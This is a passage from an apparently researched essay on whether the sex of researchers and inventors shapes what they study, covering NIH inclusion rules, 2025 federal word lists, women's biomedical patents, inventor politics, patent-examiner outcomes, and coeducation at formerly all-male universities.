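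Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a trial gives half its participants a drug and half a placebo, and is just large enough to detect the drug's overall effect. If half the participants are women, the estimates for women and men each come from half as many people, so each is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the overall estimate. The difference between them combines both errors, making it twice as uncertain as the overall estimate. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of participants, the trial would need four times as many people to detect a sex difference as large as the drug's overall effect, and sixteen times as many to detect one half that size.

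Under NIH's current rules, set out in its *Revision* (2025), the large final-stage trials it funds must enroll enough women and men to give separate answers for each sex only if earlier studies strongly suggest an important difference between them. If the earlier evidence is unclear, researchers must still enroll both sexes and compare them without bias, but the comparison does not need high statistical power. Where nobody has studied women properly, the earlier evidence will usually be unclear, so this weaker requirement will usually apply.

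A researcher can comply with the Act and still publish a comparison too imprecise to show anything. The Act changed who took part in trials more than it changed which questions the trials could answer.

### Moving topics without changing members

If rules and money were much of the reason women's health became a research priority, politics should also be able to reduce research on a topic, even if the same people stay in the field. Economists recently experienced something close to a test of this. In February 2025, federal agencies including the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research, began to enforce lists of unwelcome words in agency documents and grant applications. The reported terms included "gender", "racial justice" and "clean energy", as well as ordinary words such as "women" and "female". Researchers who used them risked losing current or future grants.

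In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 14,412 working papers that two economics networks, one American and one European, published from January 2020 to December 2025. Economists circulate working papers before peer review, so these papers reflect authors' choices without the delays and preferences of journals. Neither network belongs to the government, and the word lists did not apply to working papers.

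Many of the listed words have technical meanings in economics, such as "equity" for shares in a company and "bias" for a property of a statistical estimate. The team therefore used a language model to judge from context whether each listed word in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment, and counted the paper if at least one did. They counted 13.8% of all the papers.

Rohner and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare papers from US universities where the NSF's share of research spending was above the median with papers from other US universities, before and after the lists appeared. The two groups had followed similar trends since 2020. In 2025, the share of papers with listed words in these contexts fell by 7.5 percentage points more at the NSF-reliant universities (p = 0.003, so a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance if the lists had no effect).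 Over the whole period, 15.3% of these universities' papers had such content, so the extra drop was about half that share.

The result was similar with other comparison groups, although the estimates against British universities were less precise:

| NSF-reliant US universities compared with | Change in share of papers, percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Other US universities | −7.7 | 0.002 |
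| British universities reliant on research council money | −10.6 | 0.099 |
| All British universities | −7.4 | 0.043 |
| All other papers | −6.9 | 0.004 |

The team also compared authors with themselves over time, so a change in who was publishing cannot explain the result. The fall was then 4.6 points (p = 0.059), just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The fall in papers was about as large when the team left out those that acknowledged NSF money, so authors without an NSF grant seem to have been cautious too. Comparisons between groups that the lists should not have affected showed no significant change, and neither did writing about economic inequality.

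Before 2025, women in the sample were about 8.5 points more likely than men at the same university to write abstracts with these words. At that rate, raising women's share of authors by 10 points would raise the share of such papers by less than 1 point, and women's share would have to fall by 54 points to explain the 4.6-point fall in such papers. The word lists had their effect within a year, and Rohner and colleagues found no significant difference between women's and men's responses.

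Some of the change may be only in wording. Research projects in economics often take years, so many papers released in early 2025 must have been nearly finished when the lists appeared. Economists could more easily rewrite an abstract or hold back a paper than choose a new subject. Estimates from the full texts also pointed downward but were less precise, and the papers did not get significantly shorter. When the team counted any listed word in an abstract, regardless of context, the fall in papers was 3.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.318). Rohner and colleagues interpret their findings as self-censorship in the choice of topics, but their strongest evidence is about how economists describe their work to readers who might include a funder.

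The comparison may also understate the effect, because some of the comparison universities were probably under pressure too. A university with a large medical school can have a low NSF share and still depend heavily on NIH funding.

### The position after 2025

The requirement to include women in clinical research has so far survived the 2025 change of administration. NIH reissued its inclusion policy that July, to take effect a month later. Women must still take part in all the clinical research NIH funds unless there is a compelling reason against it, and cost is still not an acceptable reason for leaving them out of a trial. The new version replaces "sex/gender" with "sex" to comply with a presidential order on "gender ideology". Researchers can compare female and male patients as before, but those who study gender as a social factor, such as the effect of caring duties on women's recovery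 from illness, now work under a policy that no longer mentions gender.

The 1993 Act protects the inclusion rule because NIH can revise its own guidelines, but only Congress can repeal the law behind them. Grants lack this protection, and Rohner and colleagues cite a count of 1,996 that the NSF had canceled or suspended by January 2026. The inclusion rule governs who takes part in the trials NIH funds, so the agency could still fund fewer trials on endometriosis or menopause.

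## Do women inventors patent different things?

NIH's inclusion rule covers whom researchers enroll in the trials it funds, but inventors face no comparable rule about which diseases to work on, so their patents show what they and their employers chose to pursue. Women made up 3% of US inventors in 1976 and 14% in 2023, according to Brouillette (2025). In biomedicine, women's patents concern women's health more often than men's do, and the inventors' politics explain very little of the gap. It is less clear whether the gap would stay the same size if many more women became inventors.

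### How software sorted 441,504 patents

Koning, Samila and Ferguson's 2021 article in *Science* covers US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. As Koning explains in *Too few women get to invent*, published in The Conversation, the team ran the title, abstract and start of the summary of 441,504 patents through the Medical Text Indexer. The National Library of Medicine uses this program to suggest subject headings for journal articles, including the "Female" and "Male" headings that Sugimoto's team counted.

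*Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson 2019), an early draft, describes the tagging in more detail. The program read the first 2,500 characters of each patent and returned a scored list of headings. The team discarded the lowest-scoring headings and kept at most 25 per patent. Otherwise, if patents became broader over the years, they would have received the "Female" heading more often just because they had more headings. The "Female" heading covers work on female organs, diseases, bodily processes or genetics.

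The team scored the two headings separately, and Koning reports that inventors' patents leaned toward the needs of their own sex. If women simply did more applied work, closer to patients, their patents would have received both headings more often than men's.

The team inferred inventors' gender from their first names, assigning one only if the name belonged to that gender at least 95% of the time in its dictionaries. This method determined the gender of every inventor on 80% of the patents, and of the first-listed inventor, whom the team treated as the leader, on 92%.

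Moore, Yaqub and Sampat point out that nobody had directly studied how reliable the indexer is on documents other than journal articles. Random indexing mistakes would make the gap between women's and men's patents look smaller than it is. But if women mention female patients more often than men do when describing the same invention, the measured gap would be too large. Koning and colleagues got comparable results in the draft with a keyword search, but that method would pick up the same difference in wording.

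### The gap between women's and men's patents

All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce a female-focused patent, and majority-female teams were 18% more likely. Women's patents were more likely to be female-focused in all 35 years. In The Conversation, Koning writes that men were more likely to patent on topics such as "erectile" or "prostate" than on "menopause" or "cervix", while women's patents more often dealt with conditions such as breast cancer and postpartum preeclampsia. The pattern also held for conditions that affect both sexes unequally, with men more often working on Parkinson's disease and sleep apnea, and women on lupus and fibromyalgia.

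Women were at least half of the team on only 6.3% of the patents in 1976 and 16.2% in 2010. Biomedical patents as a whole therefore focused more on men's needs for most of the period. In three of the period's last five years, however, the US granted more female-focused than male-focused patents. Male-majority teams produced hundreds more male-focused patents than female-focused ones in 34 of the 35 years, so in at least two of those three years the overall female-focused lead came from other teams' patents.

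The gap was larger when women had more control over the work. In the June 2019 draft, teams with any woman on them were 19% more likely than other teams to focus on women, and teams led by women were 26% more likely. In the July draft, Koning and colleagues reported that the link was also stronger for women who invented alone. This could be because women use their authority to choose topics they care about, or because women who already work on women's health tend to found their own teams and recruit other women.

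Women inventors can produce more female-focused patents by working on endometriosis instead of asthma, or by tailoring treatments to women for diseases that affect both sexes. Koning's team looked for the second choice by comparing patents within narrow disease areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. Women were still more likely than men to aim their inventions at women's needs, so the choice of disease doesn't fully explain the gap. As with the medical papers, the comparison can't rule out selection.

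The team found a smaller gap in published research, where women's discoveries were 12% more likely than men's to benefit women. Papers usually come before patents, so the gap exists before anyone applies for a patent. It may widen afterward because many women don't go on to patent their discoveries. In 2010, majority-female teams produced nearly 33% of published discoveries but only 16.2% of patents, and Koning writes that female scientists are 40% less likely than male scientists to commercialize their ideas. If the women who do patent are those most committed to women's health, their patents are a poor guide to what the others would invent. But the two gaps may differ only because the 35% gap in patents is between all-female and all-male teams, while the 12% gap may come from a looser comparison.

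### Rebuilding the estimate of 6,500 missing inventions

Koning's team calculates that if women and men had been equally represented among inventors from 1976 to 2010, there would have been about 6,500 (12%) more female-focused inventions. That implies an actual total of about 54,000 female-focused patents. The World Economic Forum's *A lack of female scientists means fewer medical treatments for women* (2022) gives totals of 373,774 patents by men and 56,286 by women, so women had 13% of them.

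If women's patents were 35% more likely than men's to be female-focused, a total of 54,000 female-focused patents implies rates of about 12.0% for men's patents and 16.3% for women's. If women had half of the patents, with these rates and the total number of patents unchanged, about 159,000 patents would move from men to women, and each would become about 4.2 percentage points more likely to be female-focused. This would add about 6,700 female-focused inventions, which matches the published figure allowing for rounding.

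The match suggests that the 6,500 depends on a lead of about 35%, the gap between all-female and all-male teams. The result is much smaller with the other gaps that Koning's team measured:

| Women's lead over men | Men's patents that are female-focused | Women's patents that are female-focused | Additional female-focused inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (all-female teams) | 12.0% | 16.3% | about 6,700 (12%) |
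| 18% (majority-female teams) | 12.3% | 14.5% | about 3,500 (6%) |
| 12% (published discoveries) | 12.4% | 13.9% | about 2,400 (4%) |

The first row is the best guide if the additional women would work like today's all-female teams. If most of them joined mixed teams, the second row is more realistic. The third may be closest if the new inventors were women who already publish research but do not patent it, the group Koning thinks it would be quickest to help.

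Every row relies on the assumption that the association between gender and topic is causal. If the 35% came entirely from selection, because women's-health projects drew women, and men would have done the same projects when no woman was available, equal representation would have added no female-focused inventions.

The calculation also assumes that the added women would behave like the existing ones, but they might not. In the 2019 draft, Koning and colleagues argue that organizations that have long favored men tend to promote women who share the prevailing attitudes. They also note that junior scientists have little say over their topics. Both points suggest that later and more senior women would have a larger lead than the pioneers. But if many women enter a male-dominated profession because they are interested in women's health, those who came later would have a smaller lead.

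A third assumption is that men would not change what they work on. Men might have left women's health as women took it up, which would have reduced the gain. The draft reports evidence that women did not merely replace men in these areas, and that invention for diseases that mainly affect men did not appear to slow.

The reconstruction also keeps the total number of patents fixed and replaces men with women. If women had instead matched men's 373,774 patents without displacing any, there would have been about 317,000 more patents. About 52,000 of these would have been female-focused at women's rate, compared with about 38,000 at men's rate. Most of the gain in female-focused patents would then have come from the larger volume of invention, and only about 14,000 from women's different choices.

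By the same kind of arithmetic, women's entry had a small effect up to 2010. According to the draft, the share of biomedical patents with at least one woman inventor rose from about 12% to 35% after the 1970s, and the share of female-focused patents rose from roughly 9.5% to 13.5%. A 19% lead on a rate of about 11% is 2 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 23-point rise in women's participation gives a composition effect of about half a point, an eighth of the 4-point rise in female-focused patents. Koning and colleagues attributed nearly half of that rise to patents with women inventors, but all-male teams might have filed some of those patents too. Most of the rise must have come from both women's and men's teams turning to women's health more often.

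### Are women inventors different because of their politics?

Women in the United States are more likely than men to be Democrats, and Democrats are more likely to support abortion rights and public action on women's issues. If Democrats of both sexes invent more for women's health, party affiliation might explain the gap between women and men.

Dossi and Morando (2026), in *Polarized Technologies*, linked patents granted from 2001 to 2023 to voter registration records in Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. Most voters in these states register with a party because only registered members can vote in its primary. The researchers matched 95,600 inventors, 36% of them Democrats and 35% Republicans. They counted a patent as women's health if its abstract contained terms such as "endometriosis" or "abortion" and it belonged to one of several related technology classes. People who checked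 100 of these patents by hand agreed with 80 of the classifications.

Democratic inventors were 35% more likely than Republican inventors to have patented in women's health. This comparison adjusts for sex, birth year, county, broad technical field and the years in which the inventor received patents. Without the adjustments for sex, age and field, the gap was 68%, so those three factors accounted for part of it. The result was similar for people who had registered with their party by age 21, before their work could have influenced their politics.

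In an earlier version that used two states, *Political ideology and innovation* (2023), the party gap was also present among male inventors. It is still there in the larger sample, at 32% among men and 36% among women. The estimates imply these chances that an inventor ever patented in women's health (the Democratic figures add the adjusted party gap to the Republican average):

| | Republicans | Democrats |
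|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Women | 1.3% | 1.8% |

A Republican woman was about twice as likely as a Democratic man to have a patent in women's health. In a model that included gender, party and other factors, women were 0.68 percentage points more likely than men to have such a patent, and Democrats were 0.19 points more likely than Republicans.

Politics could explain only a small part of the gender gap. Among the inventors in the sample, 49% of the women and 34% of the men were Democrats. Multiplying this 15-point difference in membership by the party gap of 0.19 points gives 0.03 points, or about 4% of the gender gap. Even with the larger party gap found among women (0.47 points), the share would be only about a tenth.

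The survey evidence also counts against politics as the main explanation. Dossi and Morando calculate that women are only 4% more likely than men to support abortion rights, while Democrats are 35% more likely than Republicans. If views on abortion were the main reason inventors worked on women's health, party would matter much more than sex, but in the patents the gap between the sexes is more than three times the gap between the parties. Something that differs more between women and men than their politics must be responsible, such as their experience of the health conditions, their training or the jobs that employers offer them.

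The party gap shows that a field's topics can depend on its members' views as well as their demographics. By about 2015 the gap had widened, and by a similar amount among inventors born before 1962, most of whom were already working when the data began. This suggests that established inventors change subjects as politics changes. Changing times could also explain much of the growth in women's health patents that the entry of women inventors can't.

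It is unclear how much of the party gap comes from inventors' own choices. The 2023 version attributed the pattern to inventors joining different firms. In the newer version, Dossi and Morando argue that personal choice also plays a part, but when they compared inventors within the same organization, the party gap in women's health was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That comparison left out more than 60% of the organizations, especially small ones, where much of the women's health work takes place. Employers may also explain some of the difference between women's and men's patents. Koning's team compared women and men working on the same diseases, but a company that makes products for women may hire more women.

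### Do inventors resemble their customers?

Medicine is a good field for testing whether inventors choose topics that concern their own group, because women's and men's bodies differ. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social push and the direction of innovation*, accepted by the *American Economic Review*, studied the whole economy and found that innovators in the United States and Finland tend to create products bought by people similar to them in sex, social class and age.

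In the 2023 working version of *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel matched the monthly phone app use of 10,000 Americans to the founders of the start-ups that made the apps. For groceries and other packaged goods, they used barcodes to link the purchases of 40,000 to 60,000 households to manufacturers, and then to those companies' founders and inventors. They covered the rest of the economy with spending surveys and patent records, and used Finnish administrative data to find the parental income of inventors and entrepreneurs.

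Innovators from high-income families were less likely to patent or start a firm in a "necessity" industry such as food and more likely to do so in a "luxury" industry such as finance. Innovators resembled their customers both across industries and across firms within the same industry. Because this resemblance also appears for class and age, the gender gap in patents looks like one instance of a broader pattern.

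The figure of 6,500 assumes that additional women inventors would behave like existing ones. The best available support is Einiö and colleagues' finding that inventors' tendency to resemble their customers in sex stayed stable for 25 years while women's share of inventors rose by 30%. But Koning's team imagined equal representation, which would require women's share of biomedical patents to nearly quadruple from 13%, a much larger increase than the one Einiö's team observed.

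The resemblance alone does not show that an inventor's background causes the choice of product. For example, a cosmetics firm may recruit women because it sells to women. The team's evidence on causes comes mainly from a comparison of Finnish students who had different classmates, which is now in a separate paper, *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025).

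Einiö and colleagues also put the pattern into a mathematical model of economic growth. In the 2023 version, the barriers that keep women from becoming inventors make the cost of living 18% higher for women than for men, because fewer new products suit women's needs. Removing the barriers raises long-run growth in the model from 2% to 3.4% a year. Both results depend on the model's assumptions about how much talent the barriers waste. The growth figure also includes the gain from having more talented inventors of any kind, so it does not isolate the effect of a change in topics.

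### Does the patent office filter women's inventions?

All of the figures from Koning's team describe granted patents. If examiners reject women's applications more often than men's, the patent record understates how much women invent and could also misrepresent what they invent.

Jensen, Kovacs and Sorenson (2018) found that men's and women's results at the US patent office differed less when they compared applications in the same technology class, but the remaining gap was substantial. Women were 7% to 21% less likely than men to secure a patent, according to the summary in *The Gender Gap in Academic Patenting*, and the office cut back women's claims more than men's.

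A penalty that fell equally on women's applications in every subject would reduce the number of female-focused patents by women without changing their share of women's patents, so it would not affect the 35% figure. If the penalty of 7% to 21% had applied to all of women's biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010, removing it would have added about 4,000 to 15,000 patents by women, about 700 to 2,400 of them female-focused at the 16.3% rate. The 35% figure would be too low if examiners were especially hard on women's applications about women's health, but none of these studies tested for that.

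*The institutional dynamics of inequality for women inventors* (Sowrirajan, Whalen and Uzzi, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) found no gap between women's and men's patent applications for highly conventional inventions, which combine technologies in familiar ways. It did find a gap for unconventional inventions, which combine technologies that inventors rarely put together.

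*High-Impact Innovations and Hidden Gender Disparities in Inventor-Evaluator Networks*, a 2024 preprint by Sowrirajan, Whalen and Uzzi, measured how unconventional patent applications were. For each pair of technology classes on an application, it compared how often the pair had occurred before with how often it would occur by chance. A system that combined patient monitoring with wireless internet counted as unconventional, for instance, and a new X-ray scanner as conventional. The preprint covers 6.6 million applications in three countries, but the measure needs at least two technology classes per application, which left 392,791 in the United States.

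In the preprint, women's chance of getting a patent fell behind men's by up to 14.9 percentage points as inventions became more unconventional. Women's applications were about as unconventional as men's in most technical fields, so the gap did not come from women attempting more unusual inventions.

Women had their highest success rates with male examiners, which counts against the explanation that male examiners undervalue women's work. Female examiners were 8.1% less likely than male examiners to grant women's applications. Sowrirajan and colleagues attribute this to inexperience. Female examiners left the patent office earlier than men, so on average they had examined fewer applications, and less experienced examiners rejected more, especially when the invention was unconventional. On appeal, judges overturned inexperienced examiners' decisions more often, which suggests that many of the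 additional rejections were mistakes. The office assigned women's applications to female examiners about 17% more often than expected by chance, and gave examiners less time for the technical areas in which women tended to apply.

In the preprint, an all-female team with an inexperienced female examiner had a 37.1% chance of getting a patent for an unconventional invention, compared with 81.8% for an all-male team with an experienced male examiner. The two cases differ in the inventors' sex, the examiner's sex and the examiner's experience, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

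In this study, "unconventional" describes an invention's mix of technologies, regardless of whether the invention is for women, so a treatment for menopause can be conventional. The study shows how the patent office may reduce the number of patents women obtain, but not that it suppresses women's health inventions in particular.

The study bears on the idea that newcomers can redirect a field once they are in a position to judge other people's work. Female and male examiners with the same amount of experience accepted unconventional applications at nearly identical rates. Hiring more women as examiners would not have helped women inventors if the new examiners were also inexperienced. Sowrirajan and colleagues estimate that the office could have granted 13% more potentially high-impact inventions if it had reassigned half of the unconventional applications from majority-female teams that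 went to inexperienced female examiners, giving them to experienced female examiners instead.

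## What do natural experiments show when newcomers enter universities?

Selection could explain why women's papers and patents differ from men's, so natural experiments are a better test. Truffa and Wong (*American Economic Review*, July 2025) studied 76 all-male US universities that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. They estimate that three to six years after the change, researchers at these universities published 44% more papers related to gender than they otherwise would have. Men who already worked there wrote much of the additional research.

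The newcomers in this study were mainly undergraduates, who do not belong to a research field, so it is a strong test of the exposure effect but a weak test of the composition effect.

### Why the universities admitted women when they did

By 1924, more than three-quarters of American students attended mixed universities. The universities that still excluded women in 1960 included several important research universities, such as Yale, Princeton and Johns Hopkins. The published article's *Online Appendix for “Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research”* lists all 76 and the year each became mixed, from Case Western Reserve University in 1960 to Washington and Lee University in 1985. Forty-eight of them became mixed between 1968 and 1972.

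According to the historians whom Truffa and Wong cite, all-male universities began admitting women mainly for financial reasons. By the late 1960s the strongest male applicants no longer wanted to study without women, and applications to these universities were falling. Yale's president, Kingman Brewster, told alumni in 1967 that his concern was less what Yale could do for women than "what can women do for Yale". Administrators made the decision, and women arrived soon afterward.

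Consistent with this account, the high school grades of entering students fell in the years before a university admitted women and rose immediately afterward. Spending and revenue per student also seem to have fallen beforehand, although those data are noisy. The year a university admitted women was unrelated to how many researchers it had in 1960 or how many of them were women. It was related to the type of college, its age and its religious affiliation, but the results held when Truffa and Wong controlled for these.

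Student demand for mixed campuses was part of the social change of the 1960s, so universities' decisions to admit women were not independent of the women's movement. The method requires only that the timing of a university's decision was unrelated to how fast its professors were turning to research on gender for other reasons. Truffa and Wong counted how often student newspapers mentioned "women's rights", "civil rights" and "war protest" between 1960 and 1980, and found that trends in activism on a campus did not predict when it admitted women. But students wrote these newspapers, so they are only indirect evidence of professors' interests.

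### How software counted papers about gender

Truffa and Wong used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million publications, including about one million by researchers at the 76 universities. They built a list of keywords such as "female", "woman" and "mother" by taking the 20 words most closely related to "gender" in a word-finding tool and adding five synonyms for each. They left out words for men because researchers historically treated men as the standard subject. They counted a paper as gender-related if its title or abstract contained at least one keyword.

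The main analysis covered only fields where such research is plausible, namely the social sciences, the humanities, biology, medicine and environmental science. Adding physics, chemistry and the other fields made almost no difference to the results.

Three assistants classified 540 of the gender-related papers to see what the keywords had identified. About 66% had gender as a topic, such as a study of how recently divorced women change the amount they work. Another 29% were on other topics but compared the sexes or included both, such as a study of how household tobacco smoke affects nonsmokers' breathing. The remaining 5% did not belong in the count.

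The keywords were worse at finding all the papers that qualified. Truffa and Wong read 100 papers the keywords had missed and found that 5% of them studied both male and female subjects. Since the keywords picked out only about 5% of all papers, this implies that they missed roughly as many qualifying papers as they found. A sample of 100 is too small for a precise figure, but the missed papers matter because a researcher who had always studied both sexes could enter the count just by starting to say so in the abstract.

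Truffa and Wong checked in two ways whether researchers had changed only their abstracts. In medicine, they used the National Library of Medicine's indexer, the program that Koning's team ran on patents, to find research on conditions that are more common in women, and the number of these papers also rose. For the second check, they collected the full texts of 1,134 articles by incumbents who had first used a gender keyword in a title or abstract after their university admitted women. These researchers used gender words more in the body of their articles too. This sample can't show how many researchers changed, because it includes only those who did.

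### The 44% rise and the years before it

The August 2024 working paper gives the estimates below. Each compares the number of gender-related papers with the number in the year before a university admitted women, adjusted for national trends in each discipline and for the total number of papers.

| Papers counted | Two to five years before | First three years of mixed classes | Three to six years after the first |
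|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | +2% | +15% | +44% |
| All researchers, keyword in title | +19% | −1% | +11% |
| All researchers, keyword in abstract | −1% | +18% | +43% |
| Incumbents only | +8% | +22% | +57% |

The column for the earlier years tests for parallel trends. If professors at these universities had already been turning to gender faster than professors elsewhere, there would have been fewer gender-related papers two to five years before the change than in the final year before it, and the figures would be clearly negative. None of them differs significantly from zero. A small earlier trend is still possible, though, because Truffa and Wong's standard errors imply that the first figure could be anywhere from about −14% to +22%.

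It makes sense that the effect grew over time, because papers take years to write and publish. The 44% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 85%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

So many of the universities began admitting women within the same five years that few were left by the mid-1970s for comparison. Truffa and Wong therefore repeated the analysis with other comparison groups, including universities that had admitted both sexes since before 1940 and colleges that stayed all-male or all-female. The results were similar. They also got similar results with an estimator that allows the effect to differ between early and late adopters, and when they left out any single university. When they assigned universities random dates for admitting women, they rarely found effects as large as with the actual dates.

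The main estimate has also changed little between versions of the study. Truffa and Wong (2022), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and Direction of Scientific Research*, estimated a rise of 42%. The 2024 working paper and the published article both give 44% for 76 universities, and both attribute much of it to male incumbents. The published article's appendix also repeats the working paper's starting figures, such as women's 12% share of researchers. The 57% for incumbents and the breakdown of the effect described below come from the working paper. Truffa and Wong (2025) have put their data and code in a public archive, so other economists can rerun the analysis.

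The 44% is the additional growth in gender-related publications that Truffa and Wong attribute to admitting women. Total growth between 1960 and 1990 was much larger, because research on gender was expanding everywhere. The University of Michigan's *Rise of coeducational campuses spurred broader avenues of research*, an interview with Truffa, instead introduces the 44% as the growth over those decades.

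### How much research is 44%?

Before the change, the average university in the sample published about 128 papers a year, about 4 of them gender-related. The change added 1.8 gender-related papers a year, which would raise their share from roughly 3% to between 4% and 5%. Truffa and Wong calculate that one additional paper a year came with every 77 additional women in a graduating class. The 57% rise among incumbents was from 0.05 to 0.08 gender-related papers per person per year, or about one additional paper a year for every 35 researchers.

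Percentage increases look large when the starting number is small. The number of gender-related papers per university also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14, more than three times the average, so a few large universities published most of them. When Truffa and Wong estimated the effect on the share of a university's papers that were gender-related, instead of the number, it was not statistically significant. That test could detect only a rise of about 1.6 percentage points or more, and the 1.8 additional papers amount to about 1.4 points. The share result is therefore compatible with the main finding but does not confirm it.

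The number of papers with a keyword in the abstract rose by 43%, but the number with one in the title did not rise significantly. Papers with a keyword only in the abstract were less likely to have gender as their main subject. Much of the increase therefore came from researchers including women or comparing the sexes in work on other subjects, and less came from researchers taking up gender as a specialty. Because changing subjects is difficult, we would expect small changes like these.

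*Diversity and scientific focus* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, charts women's share of US bachelor's degrees and the share of papers related to gender from 1900 to 2015. Both shares rose until about 1940, fell after the Second World War and rose again from the 1960s. On its own the chart is weak evidence, because the women's movement could have raised both shares after 1960.

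Truffa and Wong estimate that women's growing share of undergraduates explains 19% of the growth in gender-related research between 1960 and 2015. That figure assumes that admitting women raised the share of gender-related papers by 0.8 percentage points. If the rise was 1.4 points, as the count of papers implies, the same calculation gives about a third of the growth. Either way, most of the growth had other causes. The calculation also assumes that enrolling more women had as strong an effect at universities that had been mixed for a century as admitting the first women had at Yale.

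### Was it the students?

Admitting women could have coincided with other changes at the same university. Truffa and Wong tested several:

- Universities might have moved money toward departments that study gender, but research spending did not shift that way.
- Mixed universities might have become better at recruiting scholars in fashionable subjects, but research in each field's fastest-growing subfields did not jump in the same way.
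- The number of graduate students and the share of women among them did not change, which leaves undergraduates as the likelier source.

The effect came mainly from universities where women's share of graduates rose most. At universities above the median, that share rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 11 points at the others. Truffa and Wong acknowledge that campuses already more interested in women's issues may have attracted more women, so this comparison shows only a correlation, even though it uses data from a natural experiment.

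### Who wrote the additional papers?

Admitting women did not increase the number of researchers at a university or the number of papers each published. The typical researcher must therefore have become more likely to write about gender, either because different people now worked at the university or because the same people changed their interests.

Women's share of assistant professors rose by 4.8 points from 13%, or about 2.4 more women per university, but did not change detectably in the higher ranks. Truffa and Wong used the kind of decomposition in the worked example at the start and found that the change in faculty gender explains 6% of the rise in gender-related papers. The other 94% came from women and men each writing more about gender than before, with men alone accounting for 65% of the total rise.

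The 94% includes newly arrived researchers, so exposure doesn't account for all of it. After the change, researchers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have an earlier connection with gender research, such as having written or cited a paper on it or worked with someone who had. Universities that needed courses on gender may have hired people who could teach them, and researchers interested in gender may have preferred to work at mixed universities.

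To isolate the exposure effect, Truffa and Wong followed everyone who had published at the university before it admitted women and compared each person's research with their own earlier research. This comparison produced the 57% rise, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 104%. Some incumbents left, and those who stayed may have been more open to the subject, but Truffa and Wong calculate that departures cannot explain most of the rise. The effect is clear among male incumbents. There were few women incumbents, so the estimates for them are too fragile to support a conclusion.

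By a separate calculation, changes among incumbents account for at least 46% of the overall increase. The 6% and 46% figures come from different methods, so they and the remaining shares need not add up to 100%. Given both figures, newly arrived researchers of both sexes who were already interested in gender could have contributed a large share, perhaps nearly half.

The best causal study on this subject therefore finds mainly an exposure effect, caused by students, and a small composition effect from having more women among the researchers. This supports the claim that researchers' surroundings influence what they study, but gives much less support to the claim that their own demographics do.

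The 6% figure is a poor guide, however, to what a large influx of women researchers would do. Two or three more assistant professors is a small change in membership, and six years is a short time in a profession where people hold tenured posts for decades. Women hired in a university's third year of mixed classes had barely begun to publish when Truffa and Wong's study period ended.

### How students could change a professor's research

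Truffa and Wong looked for three ways the arrival of women students could have influenced incumbents, but the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

**Courses.** Truffa and Wong counted the courses whose titles or descriptions contained one of their keywords in the catalogs of 22 universities that had put theirs online in full. After a university admitted women, it offered about 5.1 more such courses a year, and their share of all courses rose by 0.7 percentage points. This fits the story of Roy Schafer, whose women students at Yale challenged him over Freud. But Truffa and Wong had no data on who taught which course, so they could not check whether the professors teaching these courses were the ones who changed their research. New teachers already interested in gender may have offered many of the new courses.

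**Research subjects.** Psychologists often run experiments on their own undergraduates. In 1966, 73% of the articles in one leading psychology journal used college students, mostly men in introductory courses. Psychologists at an all-male university could therefore hardly study women without recruiting off campus. After these universities admitted women, the rise in gender-related psychology papers came mainly from experimental work. Truffa and Wong found little sign of this in biology and medicine, where researchers also run experiments but rarely on students.

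The psychology result is the most concrete of the three, and it could have occurred without any professor becoming more interested in women. Once half of the volunteers in an introductory course were women, a psychologist who kept asking the same questions would have had women in his data and could report a sex difference without extra effort. Truffa and Wong note that they cannot distinguish this explanation from professors being inspired to study women. The distinction matters for other fields because historians and mathematicians do not use students as data.

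**Co-authors.** Among incumbents who published in a given period, the chance of writing a gender-related paper rose by 2 percentage points to 10%. The chance of writing one with a woman at the same university rose by 0.9 points to 2.9%, which accounts for nearly half of the increase. Male incumbents did not work with women more often than before, but the papers they wrote with women were more often about gender. For instance, after Yale admitted women, James Jekel, an assistant professor there, began to publish on gender-related topics with a colleague, Lorraine Klerman.

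Women colleagues may have interested these men in the subject, or the men may have become interested first and then looked for a colleague who knew about it. In the first case, the decomposition understates the importance of women researchers, because it attributes a paper that a man wrote with a woman colleague partly to a change in men's habits, although the paper might not exist without her.

### Finnish students and the firms they found

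Einiö, Feng and Jaravel found that innovators resemble their customers, which could come from an innovator's own background or from the people he or she has met. To test the effect of exposure, Einiö and colleagues studied Finnish college students whose classmates differed, partly by chance, in sex and family income, and the firms these students later founded. They reported the results in October 2025.

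Entrepreneurs who had studied with more women were more likely to aim their businesses at women. Those who had studied with more people from lower-income families were more likely to found a firm in an industry that sells necessities. Having lower-income classmates did not change how much entrepreneurs earned, so better opportunities in those industries do not seem to explain their choice.

Comparing students on different courses would reintroduce selection bias, since students who choose a course full of women may already want to sell to women. An abstract on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) describes two designs the team used earlier to avoid this problem. One used military dormitories, which the army assigned more or less at random. The other compared people at the same school whose class or year happened to have a different mix of students.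 With both, the team found that people who had lived or studied with peers from lower-income families were more likely to create necessity products as entrepreneurs.

The effects were largest among men and people from high-income families, the groups that already dominate innovation. This matches Truffa and Wong's finding that men accounted for most of the response. In the patent evidence, part of what looks like women's preference for addressing women's needs may come from women having spent more of their education among other women.

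Using a model of economic growth, Einiö and colleagues estimate that differences in college classmates explain around a quarter of the tendency of innovators and their customers to be the same sex. The other three-quarters could come from innovators' own experience, their employers or their lives before college. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The firms are also evidence about business ideas and only indirectly about research, since founding a hairdressing chain is a different decision from choosing a scientific question.

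### Newcomers who drove incumbents away

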